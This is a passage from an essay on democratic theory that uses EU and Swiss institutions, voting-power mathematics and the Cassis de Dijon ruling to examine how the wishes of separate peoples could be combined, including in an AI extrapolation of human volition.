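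The political theorist Sofia Näsström, quoted by Fossum and colleagues, writes that such a vote "indirectly takes for granted what it sets out to decide". Requiring unanimous agreement does not avoid the problem, since someone must still decide whose agreement counts. Social contract writers such as Rousseau and Sieyès allowed individuals to leave a political community they could not accept, but that right is little use to a woman in Girona who wants to stay there and have the border moved.

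Observers can try to find out whom a decision affects without holding a vote, so this might be a way to settle who should vote on it. But it is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. A plan to dam a river affects the farmers downstream if it passes and may barely affect them if it fails. Including everyone whom any possible decision might affect avoids the circularity but makes the electorate enormous.

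Many theorists leave the boundaries of peoples to history. Fossum and colleagues think this is risky, because people who do not settle their boundaries among themselves may hand the decision to a power they cannot control. Näsström suggests treating every boundary as a claim to legitimacy that remains open to challenge. List and Koenig-Archibugi, following the democratic theorist Robert Dahl, add that a group can run its affairs democratically inside a boundary whose own legitimacy is in doubt. An existing country therefore need not suspend its elections until its borders have been justified.

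It helps less with separate extrapolation bases, because someone has to list them before the extrapolation begins. An AI could instead extrapolate all of humanity first and work out how people would divide themselves on reflection. But humanity as a whole would then have authority over each people. A small people would keep its own base only if the rest of the world, once better informed, agreed that it should.

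### What membership by state costs

The EU avoids the regress by starting from states. Only a European state can apply for membership, and only a member state can leave. Estonia, with about 1.4 million inhabitants, has a vote in the Council, its own seats in the European Parliament and a veto over changes to the treaties. Catalonia has about 8 million inhabitants. They vote in European elections as individual citizens, but Spanish ministers vote on their behalf in the Council. To be represented in the Council as a people, the Catalans would first have to form a state and then win the consent of every member, including Spain.

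This rule is practical because everyone can see who the members are, and each member has a government that can make commitments and answer to a parliament. A people also cannot gain extra votes by declaring itself to be two. But the rule lets past wars, treaties and recognitions decide who counts as a people. If a theorist defends Estonia's vote by pointing to its language or public life, the same reason supports a vote for the Catalans.

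Counting peoples by member state also leaves out the peoples within each state. Schütze points to Saxony, a German region whose constitution refers to its own people, which includes citizens of German, Sorbian and other ethnic backgrounds. A member of the Sorbs, a small Slavic minority, who lives in Saxony therefore belongs to both the Saxon and German peoples, has a further tie to other Sorbs, and is an EU citizen, but she counts only as a German in the Council.

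Double membership is central to Schütze's federal version of demoicracy, in which each person belongs to a state people and to an emerging Union people. Some demoicratic theorists doubt that anyone can belong fully to more than one political people. Schütze quotes a comparison with the prisoner in Stefan Zweig's chess novella, who goes mad from playing against himself. On this view, a citizen who had to oppose herself, as a German and as a European, would be in a similar position. The comparison is unconvincing because citizens of federal countries vote in both regional and national elections, and many support policies at one level that restrain what they want at the other.

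List and Koenig-Archibugi show that membership can also vary by subject. Several people may all be Londoners when the question concerns London, but belong to different groups when it concerns a project at one university. This fits people's lives better than a single list of nations does. But somebody must then classify the subject before anyone knows who may decide it, and the dispute is often about the classification itself, as when people disagree over whether the language of a Catalan school is a Catalan matter or a Spanish one.

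Some long-settled Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia hold no country's citizenship and cannot vote in national or European elections. If peoples consist of citizens, these residents belong to no people. They would then be left out if each people had a separate extrapolation base, whereas a single base of all living humans would include them. People with two citizenships could be counted twice, once in each base. Counting them as half a person in each would restore equality between individuals, but it would treat them as half a member of each people.

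### Is there a weak European people?

European states may contain several peoples, but Europeans as a whole could also be one people. In 2025 Fossum and colleagues tested the second possibility by surveying representative samples in six EU member states (Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland), in Norway, which never joined the Union, and in the United Kingdom, which had left it. The survey was for REDIRECT, an EU-funded research project on the gap between citizens and their representatives.

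They reasoned that if the hard no-demos thesis were right, people would feel very little attachment to Europe, hold sharply opposed views on integration and widely distrust EU institutions. A weak people would show modest attachment, mostly moderate views and some trust. Respondents rated their attachment to Europe from 1 to 4. They also placed themselves on a scale from 0 ("European integration has already gone too far") to 10 (it "should be pushed further"), and rated their trust in the European Parliament and the European Commission from 0 to 10. The researchers converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the results for each person. With *A* for attachment, *I* for integration and *T*₁ and *T*₂ for trust in the two institutions, their Europeanism Index is:

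*E* = ¼ × [(*A* − 1)/3 + *I*/10 + *T*₁/10 + *T*₂/10]

Fossum and colleagues conclude that a European demos exists but is weak, uneven and dependent on national circumstances. Respondents in most of the countries felt less attached to Europe than to their country, region or city, though Hungary was an exception. Few took extreme positions on integration, and average trust was close to the midpoint. Italy, Poland, Hungary and Norway scored relatively high on the index, while France, Germany and the United Kingdom scored lower. Younger, highly educated and left-leaning people had higher scores, and gender made little difference.

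The results count against the claim that Europeans have no common political attachment at all, but they are weaker evidence that Europeans form a people. Someone who chooses 5 on all three of the longer scales and 2 or 3 for attachment scores between 0.46 and 0.54, so a middling score can come from indifference as easily as from mild loyalty. Half the index measures trust in institutions, which people may trust without feeling that they and the others who use them are one people. Fossum and colleagues suggest that some Hungarians value the EU as a counterweight to their own government, which they can do without feeling that they belong to a European people.

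Norwegians elect no members of the European Parliament and have no vote in the Council, yet they score higher on the index than the French and Germans, whose countries were founding members of the Union. This would be hard to explain if the index measured membership of a people that common institutions had created. It seems to measure goodwill towards Europe, which is relevant to the cultural test but is weak evidence of whether Europeans could act as one agent.

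Other surveys can look more encouraging. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group, cites research by the European Council on Foreign Relations in which majorities in almost all member states feel attached to the Union, and trust in it has reached its highest level since 2007. This is compatible with the REDIRECT results, since people can feel attached to Europe and still rank it below their country and city. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig reported the same order of loyalties from older figures, in which fewer than 15 per cent of people in the EU saw themselves only or mainly as Europeans, while about 40 per cent had an exclusively national identity.

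The political theorist Joseph Lacey argues that a weaker common people can exist alongside strong national peoples in a demoicracy, so calling the EU a demoicracy does not require denying that Europeans have anything political in common. Schütze describes him as the notable exception among writers on demoicracy, nearly all of whom reject a European demos. But Cheneval and Schimmelfennig also describe a "secondary" European demos that depends on national identities, media and parties, so they disagree with Lacey less than this suggests. They do not expect this demos to become strong, and they build their principles around the national peoples.

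Lacey's position fits the survey better than a simple yes or no. It also makes the choice between pooled and separate bases less stark, because people who belong weakly to a common people might accept common decisions on some subjects and refuse them on others. But if peoplehood comes in degrees, someone must decide how much of it a group needs before its majority may outvote the rest on a subject like pensions, and the REDIRECT index has no threshold for that.

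### When a people has no consistent preference

Even an agreed list of peoples would leave open what it means for a people to want something. List and Koenig-Archibugi illustrate the difficulty with three climate policies. Every country could cut its emissions (*x*), only rich countries could do so (*y*), or no country could do so (*z*). Suppose a population splits into equal thirds with these rankings:

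- One third prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*.
- One third prefers *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.
- One third prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*.

Suppose two thirds of a population prefer policy *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. The majority's preferences are circular, even though each person has a clear ranking. Whichever policy wins, two thirds of the population would rather have a particular alternative.

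List and Koenig-Archibugi doubt that such circles are common. Calculations that make them look likely assume that every possible ranking is equally probable, and small departures from that assumption can greatly reduce the risk. Researchers have found surprisingly few circles in real preferences, although List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study of preferences across countries.

A consistent majority may still be a poor sign of a common will. Suppose the group that prefers *y* grows faster than the other two, until it makes up 52 per cent of the population and they make up 24 per cent each. The circle disappears because the largest group now wins every comparison. But people disagree in the same ways as before, and it may be just as hard to get them to act together. One measure of fragmentation squares the share of people who put each option first, adds the squares, and divides 1 by the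 total. Complete agreement gives 1. In this example, the measure falls only from 3 to about 2.6.

List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore also require some internal cohesion, by which they mainly mean "meta-agreement". People have meta-agreement when they understand an issue in the same terms, even if they want different things. In the climate example, the group that puts *z* first prefers everyone cutting emissions to only the rich doing so, so it ranks both extremes above the middle option. If its members thought of the policies as a scale from more action to less, they might rank *y* second instead. Then *y* would beat both *x* and *z*, although nobody's first choice had changed. Public debate can thus give a people a coherent preference without producing consensus. This is one reason Grimm's worry about common media matters even to those who do not care about national identity.

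### The discursive dilemma

A harder problem arises when a group has to give reasons for what it does. Suppose a people is deciding whether to join a common army, and everyone agrees that it should join only if it accepts two principles:

- *P*: The country should be ready to fight for its neighbours.
- *Q*: The country may place its soldiers under a foreign commander.

Opinion divides as follows:

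| Share of the people | *P* | *Q* | *P* and *Q*, so join |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (two thirds) | Yes (two thirds) | No (two thirds) |

Each person in this population holds consistent views, but the people as a whole accepts that it should fight for its neighbours, accepts a foreign commander, and rejects the conclusion that everyone agreed would follow from these two claims. Theorists of group agency call this the discursive dilemma.

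Requiring larger majorities does not remove this problem. With *k* principles, a population could divide into *k* + 1 equal groups, one of which accepts every principle while each of the others rejects a different one. Each principle then has the support of *k*/(*k* + 1) of the people, but only 1/(*k* + 1) accept them all. With nine principles, each has 90 per cent support, but the whole set has only 10 per cent. This matters for Yudkowsky's proposal to act where extrapolated wishes strongly agree, because people can strongly agree on each of several principles and still strongly disagree about what to do.

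A parliament that wants to be consistent must overrule one of the majorities, and the order of its votes can determine which. If it accepts *P* and then *Q*, it must join the army. If it accepts *P* and then votes against joining, it must reject *Q*, which two thirds of the people accept. If it accepts *Q* and then votes against joining, it must reject *P*. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore get any of these three positions without changing anyone's views.

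Reflection would resolve some of these cases, because the dilemma requires disagreement about both *P* and *Q*. If *Q* concerned a fact, such as whether a common army would deter an attack, well-informed people might come to agree on it, and the majorities would then be consistent. Better information helps less when *P* and *Q* are both about values, as they are here. People who grow wiser may converge on values, but the definition of extrapolated volition doesn't guarantee that they will.

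### Two readings of a people's volition

Someone who wants to act on a people's volition therefore has to choose between two readings of it. On the first, it is the members' volitions combined by some rule, such as a majority vote on each question. On the second, it is the view that the people's institutions reach by reasoning from principles to a conclusion and then standing by the result. The people in the example does not want to join the army on the first reading, but it may want to on the second, if its parliament settles the principles and follows them.

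Combining the members' volitions keeps the result close to what individuals want. It also works for groups without a state, so the Catalans could have a volition whether or not Spain recognised them. But the result can be inconsistent from one question to the next. A people might affirm every premise of a policy and then reject the policy, and other peoples would find it hard to make agreements with such a partner. This reading also treats a people as only a set of individuals, so it leaves out much of what Bellamy and other demoicratic theorists value in a people, such as the compromises that a parliament works out and that citizens come to accept as their own.

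The institutional reading keeps those compromises, so a people can explain its decisions and honour them later. But most members may reject the result. The reading also favours whoever runs the institutions or sets their agenda, and it implies that a people without its own institutions has no volition. A government that jails its critics would find it especially easy to get from principles to a conclusion.

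In *Deflating the Problem of Democratic Deficit by Reconceptualising the Agential Role*, Flanagan proposes a position between these two readings. He suggests that a group decides whatever its decision procedure yields, if most of its members prefer that procedure. A law can then be a people's own even if citizens dislike it, so long as most of them support the constitution that produced it. If the constitutions of several peoples all give authority to the same European institution, its decision can be the act of each people separately, and no single European people has to exist.

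Flanagan's answer to the no-demos thesis is elegant, and it resembles Yudkowsky's idea that an extrapolation should first work out which procedure people would choose. But it counts a majority within a people whose boundaries are already fixed, so it still faces the membership regress. It also offers someone who rejects the procedure itself no more than it offers someone who merely lost a vote. The Danes in the Bundestag could object if Flanagan's majority were a majority of the enlarged Germany, but Danes who disagreed with most other Danes could not object in the same way to a Danish majority.

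Under either reading, dissenters can lose their say when their people expresses a single view. Suppose 40 per cent of every people in a union oppose a policy and 60 per cent support it. If each people reports only its majority's view, support appears unanimous across the union. In a pooled base, the opponents would still be 40 per cent of the total, and under Yudkowsky's rule a strong enough objection from them could prevent the AI from acting. Separate bases protect Danes from being outvoted by Germans, but can also exclude the views of Danes and Germans who agree with each other and are each in a minority at home.

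## Counting peoples and persons in a joint decision

A union can add up the votes of individuals or the votes of nations. If it adds up individual votes, a Dane and a German who vote the same way count together even if both are outvoted at home. The EU uses each method in a different institution, while Switzerland applies both to the same ballots. All these rules give weight to peoples as well as persons, since neither equality among persons nor equality among peoples is enough alone. The rules differ in who can block a proposal and in how many people support a winning one.

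### One dispute among four peoples

In a hypothetical union of four peoples with 60, 25, 10 and 5 million members, all of whom vote, someone proposes to permit night flights everywhere in the union. In the largest people 80 per cent vote yes, and in each of the others 40 per cent do. The proposal therefore has 48 million supporters in the largest people and 16 million elsewhere, which is 64 per cent of all persons, but it has a majority in only one of the four peoples.

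Now suppose that night flights are already legal and someone proposes to ban them. The ban has the support of 20 per cent of the largest people, or 12 million persons, and 60 per cent of each of the others, or 24 million in total.

| Proposal | Persons in favour | Peoples in favour | Majority of persons | Majority of peoples | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit night flights | 64% | 1 of 4 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
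| Ban night flights | 36% | 3 of 4 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Under a double majority rule, a proposal passes only if enough peoples and enough persons support it. If the threshold is more than half on each count, both proposals fail. Everyone who votes for the ban would also vote against permission, so the two rows differ only in the law in force when the vote takes place, not in anyone's opinion. The union therefore keeps whichever law it starts with, whether that is a ban on night flights or permission for them.

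This bias towards the status quo is easy to defend when each people currently makes its own rules. A failed proposal then leaves four separate policies on night flights, and nobody imposes anything on anyone. The defence is much weaker once a common law exists, because repealing the law takes the same double majority as passing it did. A people that has changed its mind has to live under the law until enough others change theirs.

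### States and populations in the Council

The Council of the European Union sets out its several voting rules in *Qualified majority* and *How does the Council vote?*

| Rule | Where it applies | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority | About 80% of EU laws | 55% of states (15 of 27), holding 65% of the population |
| Reinforced qualified majority | Proposals that do not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief | 72% of states (20 of 27), holding 65% of the population |
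| Unanimity | A limited list of sensitive subjects | No state votes against |
| Simple majority | Mainly procedure | 14 of 27 states |

The qualified majority is a double majority with higher thresholds than the one in the example. The Council of the European Union updates the populations it uses each year. Its *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the figures for 2026, which range from 574,250 for Malta to 83.5 million for Germany, out of a total of 452 million. The five largest states hold 66 per cent of the population, enough to meet the population condition, but they need ten more governments to meet the condition on states. The fifteen smallest states meet that condition with only 14 per cent of the population.

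A third condition protects the majority from the largest states by requiring a blocking minority to include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy hold 47 per cent of the population, which would be enough to stop any law if only population counted. Under this condition, a law passes if only those three governments vote against it, even though the 24 in favour represent just 53 per cent of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government cannot stay neutral by abstaining.

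The population condition is a second count of governments, weighted by population, rather than a count of persons. When the German minister votes yes, the Council adds all 83.5 million people in Germany to the total, including those who oppose the law. Suppose states holding 65 per cent of the population vote yes, 51 per cent of the people in each support the law, and nobody elsewhere does. The share of persons who support the law is then 0.51 × 0.65, or about 33 per cent. If only Germany, France and Italy object, the same calculation gives 27 per cent. Even these figures assume that each government votes as most of its citizens would wish.

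The distortion can also block a law that most people support. Any thirteen states can block a law, and the thirteen smallest have 9.6 per cent of the Union's population. If 51 per cent of the people in each of those states opposed a law and everyone else in the Union supported it, the law would fail with 95 per cent of the population in favour.

In the four-people union, a proposal might win 51 per cent support in each of the peoples of 60, 10 and 5 million and none in the people of 25 million. Three of the four peoples would be in favour, and the Council's method would count their whole populations, 75 per cent of the union, as supporting the proposal. Only about 38 million of the union's 100 million people would actually support it, so it would fail under a double majority that counted individual votes.

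The Council decides the most sensitive subjects by unanimity, without counting persons. The Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* lists among them foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, new rights for EU citizens, the EU's finances and the harmonisation of indirect taxes, social security and social protection. Malta, with 0.13 per cent of the EU's population, can veto a decision on any of these as easily as Germany can. Under this rule, though, a government that abstains does not block the decision. The Council also needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal if the Commission objects. This gives the Commission much of the agenda power that causes trouble in the discursive dilemma, because governments may find it easier to accept a flawed text than to agree on every amendment.

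According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Single European Act of 1986 shortened the list, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 extended majority voting again. Governments still argue over the remaining vetoes.

### Seats in the European Parliament

The European Parliament doesn't give every person equal weight either. Under the treaties' rule of degressive proportionality, larger peoples get more seats in total but fewer per head than smaller ones. No country may have fewer than six seats or more than 96, and the Parliament may have at most 750 members plus its president. The European Council (2023), where the heads of national governments meet, set the current allocation of 720 seats.

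Germany has 96 seats in the European Parliament and Malta has six. Based on 2026 populations, each German member represents about 870,000 people and each Maltese member about 96,000, so a person in Malta has roughly nine times the representation of a person in Germany. If seats were strictly proportional to population, Germany would have 133 of the 720 seats and Malta would have one.

The inequality has a practical reason. A single member could represent Malta's largest party but not its opposition, whereas six members can disagree with one another. If every country had seats at Malta's rate, the Parliament would need about 4,700 members. But because representation is unequal, the Parliament cannot claim to represent Europeans as equal individuals. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made this point in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, and used it as a reason to keep the main source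 of democratic authority in the member states.

The allocation also comes from bargaining rather than a formula. Based on 2026 populations, a Spanish member represents about 805,000 people and an Italian member about 785,000, although members from Italy, the larger country, should each represent more people. The European Council asked the Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026. In a draft report, the Parliament admits that it had considered the question before but never proposed a method.

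The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), a study for its constitutional affairs committee, proposes "proportional completion" as a way round the conflict. Countries would keep their unequal numbers of seats, and additional seats would bring each European party up to its share of the vote across the Union. A Maltese voter would still have more say than a German voter over who represents their own country, but not over the balance between left and right. This works because each member of parliament has both a country and a party, so the division of seats among countries can respect the equality of peoples while the party totals respect the equality of persons.

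Parties also let the Dane and the German in the opening example act together. If both are Greens, their representatives sit in the same group and can vote together against most other Danes and Germans. The Council has no equivalent, because each minister casts a single vote for their whole country.

### People and cantons in Switzerland

Swiss citizens vote directly on amendments to their constitution. An amendment needs a majority of all who vote and a majority of the cantons, the federation's 26 states. The majority of voters in each canton decides its vote. Six cantons have half a vote each and the rest have one, which makes 23 votes, so an amendment needs 12. Uri, with under 40,000 inhabitants, has the same single vote as Zurich, with about 1.6 million.

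Under this rule, a supporter in a canton that votes no still adds one to the national total, which would not happen in the Council. But a proposal that wins the national vote can fail for lack of a cantonal majority, as the responsible business initiative did on 29 November 2020. It would have made Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by firms they control abroad. It won 50.7 per cent of the popular vote but only 8½ of the 23 cantonal votes. Support was concentrated in the cities and in French-speaking Switzerland, as support in the four-people union is concentrated in the largest people.

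The Swiss are now arguing over whether the same rule should apply to a package of agreements with the EU, known as Bilaterals III. The government wants an ordinary majority of voters to decide. Swissinfo's *Swiss government favours simple majority referendum for EU vote* reports that the government considers this consistent with its earlier practice on treaties and the soundest option constitutionally. Opponents of the agreements reply that the package in substance changes the constitution, because Switzerland would keep adopting EU law as that law develops. The package is more likely to pass without the small rural cantons' veto, and Swissinfo quotes the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, conceding that there is "a tactical aspect to these considerations".

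Parliament has moved towards the double majority. One committee split six to six and its president broke the tie, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Swissinfo. A committee of the House of Representatives then supported the double majority by 15 votes to 10. The minority objected that attaching a constitutional amendment would prevent voters from deciding on the agreements and their implementing laws in one vote (Swissinfo, *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords*). On 1 October 2026 the Senate backed the requirement that both voters and cantons approve the deal (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal*, 2026). The package then went to the House, so the Senate's vote was not final.

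The choice of rule could decide the result. Kleinschmidt (2026), in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III*, reported calculations that the agreements would need close to 58 per cent of the popular vote to win a majority of cantons. With 55 per cent, they would then pass under the government's rule but fail under the Senate's.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig put their representatives behind a veil of ignorance to prevent this kind of calculation. Swiss politicians, who have no such veil, can estimate which rule helps their side. The Senate, where most cantons have two members whatever their size, also has an institutional interest in the cantonal vote. A double majority is easier to accept as fair if the union adopts it, and clearly defines the subjects it covers, before anyone knows which proposals it will defeat.

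### Penrose's square-root rule

The thresholds in these systems are compromises, but there are also principles for finding the right weights. The best known comes from Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, who wrote in 1946 about voting in a future assembly of nations. He assumed that each nation would cast one weighted vote, following the majority of its citizens, and he wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of affecting the outcome.

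A citizen's vote affects the outcome only if it decides the position of the citizen's own people and that people's vote decides the result in the assembly. If the chances of these two events are *a* and *b*, all citizens have equal influence when *a* × *b* is the same in every people.

To find *a*, suppose that every other citizen votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin, independently of everyone else. One more vote is decisive only if the other *n* votes split exactly in half. The chance of that is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* voters, divided by the number of ways that all of them could vote:

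*a* = C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(π*n*))

The approximation is very accurate when *n* is large. In a people of 5 million, a voter is decisive about once in 2,800 votes, and in a people of 60 million about once in 9,700. The larger people has twelve times as many members, but each is only about 3.5 times (roughly the square root of twelve) less likely to be decisive. Because *a* shrinks in proportion to the square root of *n*, *b* has to grow in the same proportion. A people's voting power in the assembly should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population.

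In the four-people union the square roots of the populations, in millions, are 7.75, 5, 3.16 and 2.24. They add up to 18.14, which gives these shares:

| People | One vote per people | Square-root share | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 25% | 43% | 60% |
| 25 million | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| 10 million | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| 5 million | 25% | 12% | 5% |

The rule gives small peoples more weight than their share of the population, but much less than equal weight with the large ones. Its only aim is to give individuals equal influence, which makes it attractive to someone who denies that peoples matter in themselves.

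If each people votes as a bloc weighted by its square-root share, and more than half the total weight decides, the three smaller peoples hold 57 per cent of the weight and can ban night flights even though 64 per cent of persons want them. Penrose's rule gives each person an equal chance of being decisive over many random votes, but it does not guarantee that the side with more persons wins a particular vote.

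A people's weight also differs from its power, meaning its chance of deciding the result. Suppose the four peoples use square-root weights and need more than half of the total. The largest people wins with any one partner, and the other three win if they all unite against it. A people's three partners can vote in eight ways. The largest people decides the result in six of them, and each of the others does so in two, so the people of 25 million has no more power than the people of 5 million, despite having more than twice its weight. Raising the threshold to 62 per cent changes the counts to five, three, one and one, which is closer to what Penrose wanted.

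With more members, power follows weight more closely. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, a mathematician and a physicist in Kraków, used this fact to design a complete rule for the Council, known as the Jagiellonian Compromise. It gives each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population and passes a law that reaches a threshold of

½ × (1 + √(total population) / sum of the square roots of the states' populations)

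With the 2026 figures, the threshold is about 62 per cent. Poland's government pushed for square-root weights in the negotiations that led to the Lisbon Treaty, but the other governments rejected them.

### Voting power in today's Council

The same method can measure the rules that the Council actually uses. It assumes that each government is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and asks how often one government's vote would change the result. Political scientists call this the Banzhaf measure, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who rediscovered Penrose's idea in the 1960s. An approximate calculation with the 2026 populations, including the rule that only four states can block, gives the following shares:

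| State | Share of population | Share of voting power | Share under Penrose's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.5% | About 12% | 10.0% |
| Poland | 8.3% | About 6% | 6.7% |
| Czechia | 2.4% | About 3% | 3.6% |
| Malta | 0.1% | Just under 2% | 0.8% |

Germany has less power in the Council than it would in proportion to its population, and Malta has far more. But both have more than Penrose's square-root rule would give them, at the expense of mid-sized states. This is because the Council's population condition uses full populations rather than square roots, which helps the largest states, while its condition on the number of states counts each state equally, which helps the smallest. Mid-sized states such as Czechia gain little from either.

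In the same calculation, only about 13 per cent of the possible combinations of votes would pass a law, which is a measure of the bias towards the status quo. Real proposals pass much more often, because the Commission drafts them to win enough votes and governments negotiate before they vote.

Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, points out that most Council decisions involve no formal vote, since the governments have a strong habit of consensus. This limits how well a power index can describe daily politics. The voting rules still matter, because a minister who knows that a vote would go badly has good reason to compromise before one takes place. Other governments also have reason to persuade a government that could join a blocking minority, but may only listen politely to one that could not.

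There is also a case for ignoring actual alliances when designing a voting rule. France and Germany may agree often today but seldom in thirty years, and a rule that gave them less weight because they now vote together would then be unfair. Treating every combination of votes as equally likely is a crude way of putting the designer behind a veil of ignorance. This assumption is easier to defend when choosing a constitution than when predicting the result of a particular vote.

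### When voters are not coins

Penrose's rule depends much more on the coin-tossing assumption inside each people. If 60 million citizens voted independently and at random, the typical gap between yes and no would be about 6,200 votes, or 0.01 per cent of the total. Real votes are almost never that close. People read the same newspapers, belong to the same parties and respond to the same events, so millions of votes shift together.

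In 2004, the American researchers Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared the assumption with election results from the United States and Europe. If it were right, percentage margins would be much smaller in large electorates than in small ones. They found that margins were only slightly smaller in larger electorates, a far weaker effect than the square-root rule implies.

This changes the weights that equal influence requires. Suppose that the share voting yes varies from one issue to the next, perhaps from 45 to 58 per cent, and by about the same amount in large and small peoples. The chance of an exact tie is then roughly proportional to 1/*n*, because the probability is spread over *n* possible totals. A citizen of a people twelve times larger is twelve times less likely to be decisive, instead of 3.5 times, and Penrose's own reasoning leads to weights in proportion to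 population. The four peoples would have weights of 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent. If each people votes as a bloc and the threshold is half, the largest would decide everything alone, so proportional weights can produce very unequal influence in practice.

The square root rule assumes that the members of each people have nothing in common. This is odd for a demoicratic theory in particular, since a common public life is one of the main reasons for treating a group as a people at all. Defenders can say that the rule is a neutral starting point for a constitution, like the assumption that governments vote independently, but being neutral between peoples is different from making this assumption about their members.

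### How alike a people's members are

In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson looked for the voting weights that would give a union's citizens the greatest total benefit on average, rather than equal influence. They assumed that each country's representative can vote only yes or no.

A representative's yes or no does not show the margin at home. A yes might come from a people that favours a proposal by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10. The union cannot tell which, but it can know how large the margins usually are. Barberà and Jackson show that a people's weight should equal the expected net benefit to its members from getting the answer their representative gives. If everyone cares equally, this is the average gap between the number of members on the winning side and the number on the losing side.

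Penrose's square-root rule is then a special case. If citizens vote independently, the average gap between majority and minority in a people of *n* citizens is √(2*n*/π), so a people's weight should grow with the square root of its population. If all members of each people agree, the gap is the whole population, so weight should be proportional to population.

Between these extremes, Barberà and Jackson suppose that each people consists of blocks that vote independently, with members of the same block thinking alike. If a block has about a million members everywhere, the people of 60 million has sixty blocks and the people of 5 million has five. The larger people's many blocks tend to cancel out, so something close to the square-root rule is best. If every people instead has five blocks, perhaps because each has the same social classes, the larger people's blocks are bigger, and weights should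 be proportional to population.

A small people may even deserve more weight than a large one. Suppose that the people of 60 million typically divides 51 to 49, a gap of 1.2 million, and the people of 5 million typically divides 70 to 30, a gap of 2 million. When they disagree, following the smaller people satisfies more persons on average. So the right weights depend on how evenly opinion divides within each people as well as on its size.

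In their model, the best threshold is half of the total weight if supporters and opponents have equally much at stake. A higher threshold makes sense if a change usually hurts its opponents more than it helps its supporters. Taken alone, a threshold of 65 per cent suits a union in which each opponent has nearly twice as much at stake as each supporter (65/35 is about 1.9). That may be true of a law that overrides a people's language policy, but it is unlikely for a law on labelling olive oil.

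The model is hard to apply to real peoples because they can be united on one subject and divided on another. Catalans might agree closely about the language of their schools but divide evenly over inheritance tax, so the ideal weights would change with each vote. Giving more weight to united peoples also creates a bad incentive. A government could gain weight for its citizens by suppressing dissent so that they look more alike, while a country with open arguments and close elections would lose weight. A union could avoid this by estimating margins only from free votes, or by fixing the weights in advance, which would make them somewhat less accurate.

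Penrose and Barberà and Jackson all start from individuals, and they give weight to peoples only because each people's opinions reach the union through a single representative. If the union can count persons directly, as Switzerland does in a referendum, the count gives the margin within each people, and no one has to estimate it. An AI that could reliably extrapolate each person's volition would also provide these margins. Anyone who still wanted the AI to give the people of 5 million extra weight would have to argue that a people has a claim of its own, beyond serving as evidence of what its members want.

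## Recognising each other's rules, opting out and leaving

Voting weights matter less when peoples have fewer things to vote on. The four peoples who could not agree about night flights could each keep their own rule without a common vote, at least until a plane that took off legally under one rule had to land where another applied. EU members already live with many differences. They accept goods and documents made under one another's laws, some stay out of policies the others share, and one has left.

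### How Cassis de Dijon works

In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, an importer in Cologne, asked to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. The German spirits monopoly replied that Rewe could import the liqueur without permission but could not sell it. According to *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Rewe-Zentral, Case 120/78* (1979), German law required spirits to contain at least 32 per cent alcohol, and cassis was not among the exceptions. Nicolaïdis gives the minimum for fruit liqueurs as 25 per cent, which cassis also fell short of. The rule applied equally to French and German liqueurs, but a German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Communities whether the law still broke the treaty's ban on import quotas and measures with an equivalent effect.

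The Court of Justice held that it did. Its judgment leads to a test with four steps:

1. Check whether the members have agreed a common rule. If they have, that rule applies.
2. If not, check whether someone lawfully made and sold the product in another member state. If so, the importing state must admit it unless it can justify a refusal.
3. Ask whether the importing state's rule serves an overriding public purpose, such as effective taxation, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. The list is open-ended.
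4. Ask whether the rule is proportionate. If a milder measure would serve the purpose, the state has to use that instead.

Germany argued that admitting weak spirits would increase drinking overall, and that a minimum strength protected buyers from unfair practices. The Court answered that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and often drank strong ones diluted, and that a label stating the strength would protect buyers well enough.

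Germany argued more convincingly that if French rules decided what shops in Germany could sell, any state that relaxed its standards could in effect legislate for all the others, without their help and perhaps without their knowledge. Common minimum standards, by contrast, needed the members' consent.

Under harmonisation, the members would agree on one minimum strength for liqueur. Germany would have a say in it, but would have to give up its own minimum, even for German distillers. Under mutual recognition, the German parliament can keep its law for liqueur made in Germany. But that law no longer determines what Germans can buy, and French liqueur sold in German shops follows a rule on which no German has voted. For liqueur this seems a small loss, since anyone who thinks weak cassis is a fraud can choose not to buy it.

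### Managed recognition and the race to lower standards

Nicolaïdis tells the later history of the case in a chapter of Nicola and Davies's *EU Law Stories* (2017). She thinks that supporters of the single market turned Cassis into a founding myth by forgetting the exceptions. The Court was more cautious. It let France keep out German woodworking machines because they were suited to German workers, who had better training, and French workers might have lost fingers using them. It also accepted a Dutch ban on a cheese additive because societies may accept different levels of risk, even though much the same poisons harm people in different countries.

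The European Commission took the principle much further than the Court had, extending recognition from drinks to all products, from product standards to the authorities that certify them, and from goods to services. It also changed the basis for recognition. A judge had to find two rules equivalent, whereas governments could recognise each other's rules out of trust, solidarity or political convenience.

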